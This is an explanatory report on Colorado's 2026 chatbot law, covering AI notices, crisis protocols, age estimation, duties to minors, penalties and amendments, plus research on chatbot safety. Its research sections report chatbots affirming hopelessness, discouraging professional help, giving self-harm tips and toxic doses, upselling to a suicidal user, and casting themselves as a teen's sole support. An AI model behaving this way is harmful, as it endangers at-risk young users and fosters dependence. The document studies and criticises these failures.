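Tobey and colleagues found that most of the laws they compared protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Such a rule gives companies little reason to find out. Only Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia limits that duty according to the risk that users could reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

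The House's text defined neither kind of method, but the August draft would set requirements. An operator could not rely solely on the age a user enters, terms of service that exclude children, or payment methods available to minors. It would have to test its method and show that its accuracy is in line with industry standards. It could collect only the data it needs to estimate age, and it could not make a government ID the only option.

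The draft gives examples of generally accepted methods. An operator could match a photo ID to a live picture of the user, or examine the online history tied to a verified email address. It could also use a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. To decide whether a method is commercially reasonable, the attorney general would consider the operator's size and resources and the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques. A small company might therefore satisfy the rule with a cheaper method than OpenAI could.

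FPF had warned against a fixed list of approved methods, citing the federal rules on children's privacy. Under those rules, regulators approve ways of obtaining a parent's consent. Companies may use other methods, but most keep to the approved ones for fear of liability, even when the technology has advanced. Colorado's draft list is open-ended, but cautious companies may still use only the methods on it.

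Another 2026 law, the Digital Age Assurance Act (SB26-051), may help operators identify minors. Under that law, the provider of a phone's or computer's operating system generates a signal of the user's age range, which app developers receive through the app store. FPF wanted chatbot operators to be able to rely on these signals instead of collecting more personal data. The August draft would require operators to use the signals, but would not let them ignore reliable evidence that a signal was wrong. The age-signal law has a similar exception, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.

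### When does an operator know that a user is a minor?

The special duties toward minors apply if the operator "knows" that a user is under 18, according to the official summary of the enacted law. The House's text was broader, applying if the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty". The difference may matter little, because an age estimate can count as knowledge under FPF's reading of the enacted law. On that reading, an operator whose own method puts a user's age at 15 can't dismiss the result as only an estimate.

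An operator also can't ignore strong evidence that a user is a minor. The August draft lists what the attorney general would consider in deciding whether an operator "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" that a user is a minor. In law, "clear and convincing" generally means highly probable, so an isolated hint would not be enough. The list includes a user's direct statement of age, repeated talk about high school, complaints from parents, and parental controls on the account. It also includes design choices that encourage users to give a false age, such as a form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date.

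The hardest case is an inconclusive age estimate. Under the draft, an operator could not conclude from it that the user is an adult. But the operator wouldn't know that the user is a minor either, and the draft doesn't specify which protections apply in the meantime. It is safest for the operator to treat the user as a minor until it has better evidence.

### A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult

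Suppose a 15-year-old opens an account and a properly tested method estimates her age at 20. The mistake alone doesn't break the law, which requires reasonable or accepted methods, not correct results. The operator doesn't know she is a minor, so the special duties don't yet apply. She gets the protections every user gets, including the notice that she is talking to AI and the suicide protocol, but not the limits on sexual content and simulated emotional dependence.

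Her conversations may then reveal the mistake. If she writes that she is 15, the August draft would require the operator to reassess the estimate, and ignoring her statement could count as willful disregard. Once the operator knows her age, the duties toward minors apply. A single question about tenth-grade biology is much weaker evidence, since a parent or teacher might also ask it. Weekly complaints about her own tenth-grade classes would be stronger evidence. But to notice that pattern, the operator has to analyse what she writes over time, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's instruction to collect as little data as possible.

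If the operator had only asked for her birth date and accepted a false one, it would have breached the draft's duty to estimate age, whether or not it knew that she was 15. Its failure to verify her age would also count toward a finding of willful disregard.

An age estimate could also mistake an adult for a minor, in which case a 25-year-old taken for 16 would get the restricted version of the chatbot. The August draft requires operators to have a process for reports that a user is really a minor, but it doesn't require one for adults who want to correct an estimate that is too low.

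## What must a covered chatbot do from January 2027?

From January 1, 2027, an operator has some duties to every user and further duties to users it knows are under 18. These duties are fairly typical. Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state laws and found that they focus on AI notices, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and false claims of professional status.

The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law describes each duty only briefly. The House's April 20 text gives more detail, and the attorney general's August draft rules quote enough of the enacted law to show that it kept much of the House's wording. But the Senate may have changed details that appear only in the House's text.

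### Duties to every user

An operator must tell every user, clearly and conspicuously, that the service is AI. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) required this only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. The House removed that condition, so ChatGPT has to give the notice even to people who already know it is AI.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an operator must give adults the notice at the start of their first conversation each day and again if they ask whether the service is human. The operator must also either repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuous conversation or keep it on the screen throughout. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day may therefore see it only once daily. Opening a new chat or switching to another character wouldn't necessarily restart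 the three hours, because exchanges across several chats can count as one continuous interaction.

When a user's prompt concerns suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must follow a protocol that refers the user to a crisis service. The Colorado General Assembly's House text lists a suicide hotline and a crisis text line as examples and excludes the police. It sets no deadline for the referral, which presumably belongs in the chatbot's reply. The introduced bill required only "reasonable efforts" to refer the user, but the House dropped that phrase.

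The protocol must also include escalation procedures for "repeated or severe crisis indicators". Under the August draft, indicators are repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions, and severe if a scientifically validated method shows a heightened risk. The draft's examples of such methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour. Juliana Peralta's messages to Hero would have met the test for repeated indicators. But neither the House's text nor the draft specifies what escalation involves, so an operator might pass the conversation to a trained employee or only display the hotline number more prominently. Neither document requires the operator to tell a parent.

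A referral also doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a dangerous answer in its next message. Operators must report any protocols they use to prevent replies that encourage or explain suicide, but the House's text doesn't separately require them to have such protocols, and the official summary of the enacted law mentions no such requirement. If a bot gave a user a hotline number and then offered to draft a suicide note, the operator might argue that it had made the required referral. The attorney general could reply that a protocol that permits the second message is not a genuine response to a suicidal user, but a clearer rule would have avoided the dispute.

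Operators may not state that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by a professional or is equivalent to professional services. The ban covers statements about health-care, legal and mental health professionals and qualified dietitians, whether they appear in advertising, the interface or the chatbot's own replies. Under the House's text, an operator breaks this rule only if it acts knowingly or recklessly.

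The introduced bill had also banned claims that imply professional status. The enacted law uses the narrower verb "states", so it might not cover a bot that calls itself "Dr. Anna" and offers weekly sessions but never claims a licence. The August draft would reduce this gap by having the attorney general consider, when judging a violation, whether the operator had controls against misleading bot names that include words such as "therapist" or "psychologist". This matters most for services such as Character.AI, where users name the bots.

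### Annual reports

Under the House's text, operators must report to the attorney general every year from July 1, 2027. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols on suicide and self-harm. The reports must not identify users, and operators need not reveal trade secrets. The attorney general can require further figures on whether the safeguards work.

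The August draft uses that power extensively. Operators would have to report their total number of conversations, so that the number of referrals can be compared with it. They would also report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and how often people complained that a minor had encountered sexual content. The department could demand the records behind any of these figures, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. A company that already files a similar report in another state could submit that report and add whatever was missing.

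One figure the draft calls for, "referral accuracy", would be easy to misread. It is the share of referrals that responded to a real sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so it leaves out at-risk users who were never referred. An operator with 95 correct referrals out of 100 would report 95% even if it had missed another 900 users at risk. The draft would also require operators to explain how they measure missed cases, but each could choose its own method, so the published figures might not be comparable.

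The first report's due date also doesn't fit the period it must cover. Under the August draft, the report is due by July 1, 2027, but covers all of 2027. Under the House's wording, it would cover 2026, before the duties began. Unless the final rules settle this, the first full year of figures may not arrive until July 2028.

### Further duties to minors

Of the operator's duties, the AI notice changes least when the user is a known minor. The notice must say that the service is "not human", and the operator must give it whenever the minor asks. The House's text also lets the operator choose among a disclaimer that stays on the screen, an intermittent audio disclaimer for a product without a screen, and a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff also presented the forms of notice as alternatives in its description of the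 enacted bill. An operator that chooses the third option must give a minor the notice at the start of every interaction, rather than once a day.

The August draft would require on-screen notices to stay visible without scrolling and be at least as large as any other text on the interface. Audio notices would have to be louder than the conversation.

Operators may not give minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase their use of the chatbot. This is narrower than a ban on all rewards. A prize wheel gives rewards unpredictably, but a badge for every seventh day of use comes on a fixed schedule. The August draft lists badges, leaderboards and login streaks among the rewards that the rule can cover, but an operator could reasonably argue that the law doesn't cover rewards given on a fixed schedule.

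Operators must take technically feasible measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for a minor, telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, or taking part in an erotic interaction with one. The enacted law also covers "intimate digital depictions", Colorado's term for realistic fake intimate images of an identifiable person. Under the August draft, the attorney general would consider whether other companies already use a safeguard and whether available technology could substantially reduce the risk. If the preferred safeguard is unavailable, the attorney general could also consider whether the operator should have redesigned the service or not released it. Parents and the bill's supporters disagree about how strict the standard is.

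The act preserves access to certain information that the state constitution protects. The House's text cites the constitutional right to abortion and the state's law on reproductive health, so an operator shouldn't treat a teenager's factual question about contraception as a request for sexual content.

Operators must also have a protocol for the chatbot to "stop engaging" when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor. The House's text did not include this duty. The official summary lists it among the duties toward known minors, so it apparently doesn't apply when an adult asks for sexual role play with a child character, although other laws might apply.

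The August draft doesn't define "stop engaging". If it means ending the conversation, the protocol could harm some of the children it is supposed to protect. A girl who tells a chatbot that an adult has sexually abused her has written a prompt about sexual conduct with a minor, but she needs to be told where to get help. A sensible protocol would refuse the sexual interaction but still respond to a report of abuse.

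Finally, operators must offer minors tools to manage their privacy and account settings. A minor must be able to control whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, and whether the company uses the minor's data to train the service. Parents must also get tools to manage these settings. Under the August draft, memory and training would be off by default. The operator could still keep data for safety purposes, such as looking for repeated signs of a crisis when the chatbot's memory is off. Neither the House's text nor the draft gives parents a right to read the conversations.

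### What counts as simulating emotional dependence?

The official summary applies the "technically feasible" standard to both sexual content and emotional dependence. The August draft instead cites "reasonable measures" as the standard for emotional dependence, which was also the standard in the House's text. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, also reports two standards in the law. The draft is the better guide because it cites the enacted law paragraph by paragraph, while the summary condenses several paragraphs into one line.

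Operators must therefore take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a reply that simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. The House's text names three things that these measures must prevent:

- an explicit claim that the chatbot is human or sentient
- a statement that simulates romantic or sexual innuendo
- role play of a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor

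Neither the House's text nor the August draft defines "emotional dependence". Read literally, the phrase "simulates emotional dependence" describes a bot that pretends to need the user, for example by saying it will be lonely if she leaves. The phrase fits less well when a bot makes the user need it, which is what worries most parents. The August draft covers both. Under that draft, the attorney general would look at whether the operator had tested its safeguards against expressions of loneliness or guilt that keep a minor talking, and against replies that encourage secrecy, urge the minor to withdraw from parents, or present the bot as the only one who understands.

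Warmth alone isn't on either list. A chatbot can sympathise with a teenager who has had a bad day, and it can remember her dog's name if she has turned on its memory. Replies such as "I'm always here for you" are harder to judge, because Juliana's family might see them as part of the harm and another family might see them as ordinary kindness. The attorney general's treatment of such a reply would probably depend on the rest of the conversation.

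### A conversation with a 14-year-old

If a 14-year-old opens a companion app and the operator knows her age, the operator must either display a disclaimer on the screen or give her the AI notice as the conversation begins.

When she asks the bot whether it is real, it must tell her again that it is AI and not human, even if a disclaimer has been on the screen all along or the bot is playing a character. "I'm real to you" would not be enough. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the bot from telling her that it is human.

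She then writes that the bot is her only friend. Under the law, the bot may answer kindly. It could say it is sorry that she feels alone and ask whether she likes talking to anyone at school. The rule on emotional dependence is meant to prevent replies like "Nobody else understands you" or "You are all I have."

An operator doesn't automatically break the law if its bot sends such a reply, because its duty is to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Under the August draft, the attorney general would consider whether the operator had tested the bot in realistic conversations with minors, checked it again after updates and promptly fixed the weaknesses it found. An operator that had never tested for this would have little defence.

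If the girl then says she has been hurting herself, the crisis protocol applies, as it would for an adult, and the bot must refer her to a service such as the 988 hotline. The House's text defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so the operator can't wait until she mentions suicide. If she has raised the subject repeatedly, or her messages suggest a severe risk, the operator must also follow its escalation procedures.

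The chatbot may keep talking to the user after the referral, but the duty on emotional dependence still applies. It would be especially dangerous at this point for the chatbot to plead with the user to stay because it would miss them. The operator must count the referral in its annual report.

### Penalties and enforcement

The enacted law appears to have no special penalty, so the Consumer Protection Act's general penalty of up to $20,000 per violation applies. Earlier versions of the bill would have replaced that penalty, because their own penalties applied "notwithstanding" it. The introduced bill set $1,000 per violation, and the House raised this to $5,000 and counted each unlawful output separately.

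The official summary of the introduced bill mentioned its special penalty, but the summary of the enacted law mentions none. On the day Governor Polis signed the bill, Healthier Colorado also cited a penalty of $20,000 under the Consumer Protection Act, with no cap on the total. Its May 13 release, issued the day after the final vote, had given $1,000 per violation. Legislators could not have changed the text between those dates, so the earlier figure was probably left over from the introduced version.

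The Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. Violations are easy to count when the AI notice is missing. If 200 users never received one, the maximum penalty is 200 × $20,000, or $4 million. Harmful replies are harder to count because a court would have to decide whether each reply is a separate transaction. The table assumes that an operator lacked the required safeguards and that its bot sent ten prohibited replies to each child.

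| Version | Penalty per violation | One child, ten replies | 100 children, ten replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill | $1,000, with no counting rule of its own | $1,000 by child; $10,000 by reply | $100,000 by child; $1 million by reply |
| House version | $5,000 for each output | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Enacted law | Up to $20,000 for each consumer or transaction | Up to $20,000 by child; up to $200,000 by reply | Up to $2 million by child; up to $20 million by reply |

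The House's penalty could sometimes be higher than the enacted one. If a court counts violations by child under the enacted law, the House's formula gives a higher total once each child has received more than four prohibited replies. The House also set a fixed amount per violation, whereas the enacted law's $20,000 is a maximum and a judge can order much less.

According to the Colorado Department of Law, lawmakers placed the chatbot law in Part 17 of the Consumer Protection Act, alongside the automated-decision law, SB26-189. Operators may argue that they should also get that law's 60 days to fix a violation. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the attorney general to let companies correct violations under the rules if he could not delay the compliance date. Crenshaw also asked that violations count as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they were systemic or the company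 had failed to correct them. On the day of the October hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups called for stronger rules.

Individuals probably can't sue under the chatbot law. According to the introduced bill's summary, the attorney general would enforce it. Part 17 barred private suits at that time. SB26-189 has since rewritten Part 17, but the attorney general still enforces it. Civil penalties under the Consumer Protection Act go to the state. A family can still seek compensation by suing a chatbot company on other grounds, such as negligence or defective design.

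## Do AI reminders, crisis referrals and age checks protect young people?

Most research on these safeguards measures what chatbots or other software do, and much less measures what happens to young people afterwards, which Colorado's legislators wanted to change. The evidence is strongest on crisis referrals, which most large chatbots already give, and weakest on reminders that the user is talking to AI.

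### Do reminders reduce attachment?

A notice that a chatbot is an AI helps a child who thinks a person is typing the replies. But many people who grow attached to a chatbot already know what it is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour and Chang, 2026) examined users' accounts of companion chatbots in a study of teenagers who rely on them too much. It found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent users from feeling guilt, grief or obligation toward it.

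The results of a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues also suggest that how a chatbot talks can matter a good deal even when the user knows it is an AI, though the study didn't test reminders. Compared with versions that avoided a relationship, relationship-seeking versions raised participants' distress at separation by 6 percentage points, their sense of being understood by 10 and their reliance on the AI by almost 3. The questions referred openly to "the AI", so participants knew what they were talking to.

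Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that AI reminders might deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. After asking a chatbot for advice about a boyfriend she feared losing, a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she seemed to have no one else. Her remark is an example of such distress, but it doesn't show that a reminder would cause it or make it worse.

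Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry about privacy. WUWM (2026) reported that people may confide more once they remember that no human is listening, although the law doesn't protect what they tell a chatbot as it protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer. An operator could reduce this risk by saying in the notice that the chat isn't confidential.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. If so, a reminder that hurts an isolated user in the moment could still help if that person then calls a friend. But the study involved adults, and it tracked their chatbot use rather than their response to reminders.

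Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. They want research on how the notices affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Until that research is done, honesty is the better argument for Colorado's notice. A child who asks whether a chatbot is real should get a true answer, regardless of how it affects her attachment to the chatbot.

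Their main concern about timing is with reminders that interrupt a conversation. Colorado's law lets operators avoid this by keeping a disclaimer on the screen, but people learn to ignore fixed banners. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) discusses this "banner blindness" in connection with hotline numbers on search pages. Users may therefore overlook a constant disclaimer more easily than a reminder that interrupts them.

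### How do chatbots respond to a suicidal user?

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, which ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

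Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending help through all ten of the user's refusals, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. For OpenAI's two pairs, the number of refusals through which the chatbot kept recommending help fell by about half.

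When a user told Claude Opus 5 that he would rather keep talking to it than call a crisis line, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked whether he was safe, but didn't mention outside help again in that reply. Of the 17 chatbots, those that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Such a reply to a lonely 14-year-old could come close to encouraging the emotional dependence that Colorado's law requires operators to prevent.

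A chatbot can keep urging a user to seek help and still give poor care. After a user refused help, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies, while the Claude models did so in more than 90%. Chatbots asked why the user didn't want help in just 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek it. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and nobody has tested which kind of reply makes a suicidal person more likely to accept help.

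The researchers didn't state an age for their simulated user, and they tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may add safeguards. They therefore didn't test how ChatGPT treats an account that OpenAI has identified as a teenager's.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps made crisis referrals much less often than general assistants, at a rate of 5.4% compared with 82.9%. The study tested public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general assistants in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played six characters in crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl.

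The researchers also counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, discouraging professional care or describing methods. At least five appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with Character.AI, depending on the character, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. But xAI's Grok 4.3 reached 82.5%, so a general assistant isn't necessarily safer than a companion app. The companion apps and Grok also produced more harmful behaviour when the user had moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan.

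An OpenAI model graded these conversations, so GPT-5.5's good result should be treated with some caution. But human graders found a similar gap between companion chatbots and general assistants a year earlier. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots on teenage cases of suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Companion chatbots named a specific source of help in 11% of conversations, compared with 73% for general assistants.

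Colorado's referral duty requires little from most general assistants but a lot from companion apps. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* found that Replika responded to suicidal thoughts by suggesting a paid upgrade.

### Hints and long conversations

Teenagers don't always say plainly that they want to die. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion bots on several scenarios, including one about a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide, but three, including both companion bots, failed to recognize what the girl meant and supported her plan. Juliana Peralta's journal phrase, "I will shift", would have been at least as hard to interpret. A protocol that depends on explicit words could pass a simple test and still fail to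 detect the risk to a child like her.

The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that models have improved at recognising direct statements. It also describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old who was harming herself. The chatbot gave harmful answers 44% of the time, and some included tips for "safer" self-harm or listed toxic doses of common medicines.

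A chatbot can also endanger users in long conversations if it becomes more distant as they reveal more. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz et al., 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. A user who had turned to a chatbot to avoid being judged might take that withdrawal as rejection. The model named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in 41% of its replies, according to Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*. The study tested only this model, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI.

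These findings also go out of date quickly. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from 2020 to 2025 and reported that no chatbot had advised users, unprompted, to put medicines, guns or blades out of reach. In the September 2026 test, two OpenAI models gave such advice in about 95% or more of their replies after a refusal. So a model can improve on one measure while a newer version gets worse on another, and a regulator who tested a chatbot only once would miss both changes.

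### Do people use the hotline?

A referral can help directly only if the person follows it, and many don't. Onie and colleagues placed a hotline advertisement beside Google searches about suicide in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed it 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or one call for every 163 displays. This rate understates how willing people in crisis are to call, because some searchers were probably not at risk and one person could see the advertisement many times.

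A trial on Koko, a peer-support app whose users were mostly young adults, tested something closer to a chatbot referral. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. Half were also asked whether they would use one, and those who were reluctant could read short answers to common worries. Among people who replied to a follow-up message hours later, 48.9% of those given the extra help said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of those shown only the list.

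However, only 41% of participants replied. If none of the others had used a service, the true rates would be about 16% and 21%. One of the researchers had also co-founded Koko. Still, the extra help was cheap and automatic. More than half of the reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, and over 40% didn't want anyone to call the police. Koko told them that fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to a police visit. A chatbot could easily do the same, but Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask about such worries.

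*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a Dutch trial in which tailored messages did no better than general advice. The participants were aged 16 and over, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the national helpline. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read a message about their particular worry clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, about a third of this reluctant group clicked through, and younger people were more likely to do so than older ones.

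Few researchers have studied these measures among the young people Colorado's law is meant to protect. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them. *Debate* proposes that chatbots offer distressed teenagers a brief, tested exercise outside the chat, instead of a scripted refusal or an improvised attempt at therapy.

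None of these trials measured suicide attempts or deaths. The review by Kelly and colleagues calls for research into how chatbots' replies affect people's health in the short and long term. Requiring a referral is still sensible, since it costs an operator very little and some people call. Operators must report the number of referrals each year, but that number doesn't show how many people got help.

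### How do age checks work, and how often do they fail?

An operator can estimate age from behaviour, a face or a document. OpenAI starts with behaviour. Its software looks at when people use ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the age they gave when they signed up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Most users don't have to do anything extra, and the estimate can change as the system gets more data. But the company has to monitor how everyone uses the service, including adults.

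In a face scan, software estimates the user's age from a selfie. The estimates are too rough to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, the best algorithm for ages 13 to 16 was off by an average of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. If an operator let in everyone estimated to be 18 or older, even unbiased software would pass about half of the users who were one day short of 18.

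Operators can reduce that problem by setting a higher threshold. Regula's *NIST age estimation results interpretation*, a guide from a company that sells such software, uses 25 as its example. Anyone who appears to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else needs a second check, often an identity document. The user photographs the document, and software can read the birth date and compare the portrait on the document with a selfie. This is more precise than an estimate, but it doesn't work for adults without suitable documents.

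NIST measures how often age-estimation software mistakes people of about 17 for 25 or older. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reports rates from 4.7% to 35.3% for the first six developers' algorithms. The best rate in a later update was 1.7%, according to the same outlet's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

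Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, of whom 8,000 are adults and 2,000 are 17-year-olds, the hardest minors to identify. If everyone takes a face scan with an age threshold of 25, the number of minors who pass as adults depends heavily on the software.

| Face-scan software | Share of 17-year-olds who pass as 25 or older | Minors missed out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the first six | 35.3% | 706 |
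| Best of the first six | 4.7% | 94 |
| Best in the later update | 1.7% | 34 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 20 either way. Real users would include younger children, whom the software should catch more often. But the software could also do worse in practice, since NIST tests it on photographs from government agencies and a teenager at home can point the phone at an older brother.

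The number of adults inconvenienced depends on how many look younger than 25. If 30% do, the operator would ask 2,400 adults for a second check. If 10% of those refused, 240 adults would be left with the teenage version. Both percentages are illustrative, and far more adults would be affected if the chatbot were popular with university students. A lower age threshold would spare many adults the second check but let more minors through.

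Checking identity documents intrudes on privacy the most, because it can connect a person's legal name with an account full of intimate conversations. "We know this is a privacy compromise for adults", OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, though it considered the trade-off worthwhile. Some adults may tell a chatbot less after submitting a passport, including about suicidal thoughts.

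NIST's tests measure only whether software gets a person's age right. Whether an age check makes a teenager safer depends on which version of the chatbot she then gets and whether she switches to an app that doesn't check ages.

### What do companies already do for minors?

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up already had extra safeguards. The teenage version blocks sexual role play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards, among other things. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can remove the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

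Character.AI went further in late 2025 and banned open-ended conversations for minors. Its poor results in the 2026 test therefore matter most for children the company mistakes for adults.

Many other companies had done less. When Brewster and colleagues examined 25 popular chatbots in 2025, only nine had any procedure for checking age, even counting those that just asked for a birth date. Seven of the 15 companion chatbots had a published policy on self-harm. Companies like these will have to do the most new work to comply with Colorado's law, especially if the final rules keep the draft's ban on relying solely on the age a user enters.

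For OpenAI, the law mostly makes existing practice an obligation that the company can't quietly abandon. The draft requires a count of minors who were first mistaken for adults. This count may be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the system works well or that the company seldom discovers its mistakes.

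## Did amendments weaken the chatbot law?

The chatbot law that Polis signed is stronger in most respects than the bill Camacho and Mabrey introduced in February. But it is looser than the version the House passed in April, mainly because the Senate widened some of the exceptions. Many of its critics wanted a flat ban on certain conduct toward children, which neither version contained.

### What the House changed

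The text introduced in the Colorado General Assembly did not require operators to estimate users' ages. Operators owed special protection only to users they knew, or were reasonably certain, were minors, so a company could avoid these duties by not finding out how old its users were. The House added a duty to estimate age. It also deleted a clause that protected the developer of an AI system from liability when another company turned the system into a chatbot, and removed an exemption for chat features inside other software.

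Other House changes helped companies. The House limited the ban on false claims of professional status to knowing or reckless claims, and it removed accountants and financial planners from the list of professions. But it added mental health professionals and dietitians to the list.

The most disputed change came on the House floor on April 20. Representative Brandi Bradley, a Republican, complained that undefined standards would protect children unevenly, because one company might "do the bare minimum and still claim compliance". Mabrey, a sponsor of the bill, replied that an amendment was coming to replace "reasonable measures" with "technically feasible" ones, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* (2026). The amendment didn't define the new phrase either, so it did little to address her complaint.

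In the Colorado General Assembly's published copy, Camacho's amendment changed the word in only one place, the duty to keep sexual content from minors. The duty on emotional dependence kept the phrase "reasonable measures". The amendment also raised the penalty and added escalation procedures for users in crisis, so it seems unlikely that it was designed to weaken the bill.

Bradley proposed a ban on "grooming behavior", which her amendment defined as a pattern of interaction that builds a minor's trust in order to increase dependence. Her examples included encouraging secrecy, escalating intimacy and "mirroring emotional language". The amendment would have prohibited operators from permitting such behaviour, whatever measures they had taken. One weakness of the definition was that sympathetic replies also mirror emotional language. Another was that the attorney general would have had to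 prove the purpose behind a machine's replies. The House rejected the amendment. Mabrey said he was willing to discuss the grooming language in the Senate, but the official summary of the enacted law mentions no such ban.

According to the Colorado General Assembly, Representative Richardson proposed a simpler rule that would have barred operators from letting a chatbot encourage a minor to withhold information from a parent, guardian or trusted adult. This would have covered ChatGPT's advice to Adam Raine not to open up to his mother. It would also have covered a chatbot that warned a child against confiding in a violent parent, so it needed an exception. The House rejected the proposal. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2026) records Representative Slaugh's attempt to reverse that decision, which also failed.

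### What the Senate changed

On May 5, the Senate committee adopted two amendments from the sponsors. One, published by the Colorado General Assembly, loosened the conditions for voice assistants and school tools. It also restored the exemption for chat features inside other software, except those that are built for companionship or are part of social media. Meta therefore can't use the exemption for a chatbot inside Instagram. Google has a better argument for exempting an assistant inside Gmail, but its separate Gemini app would still be covered by the law.

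The other amendment, also published by the Colorado General Assembly, probably leaves companies less room to claim they didn't know a user's age. It deleted the words "reasonable certainty", which looks like a concession to companies. But it also stated that an estimated age counts as knowledge, which supports the Future of Privacy Forum's reading of the law, and added the ban on willfully disregarding clear evidence.

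The same amendment widened the health-care exemption to cover services provided on behalf of health organisations. It also made clear that factual descriptions of reproductive health care are not sexually explicit.

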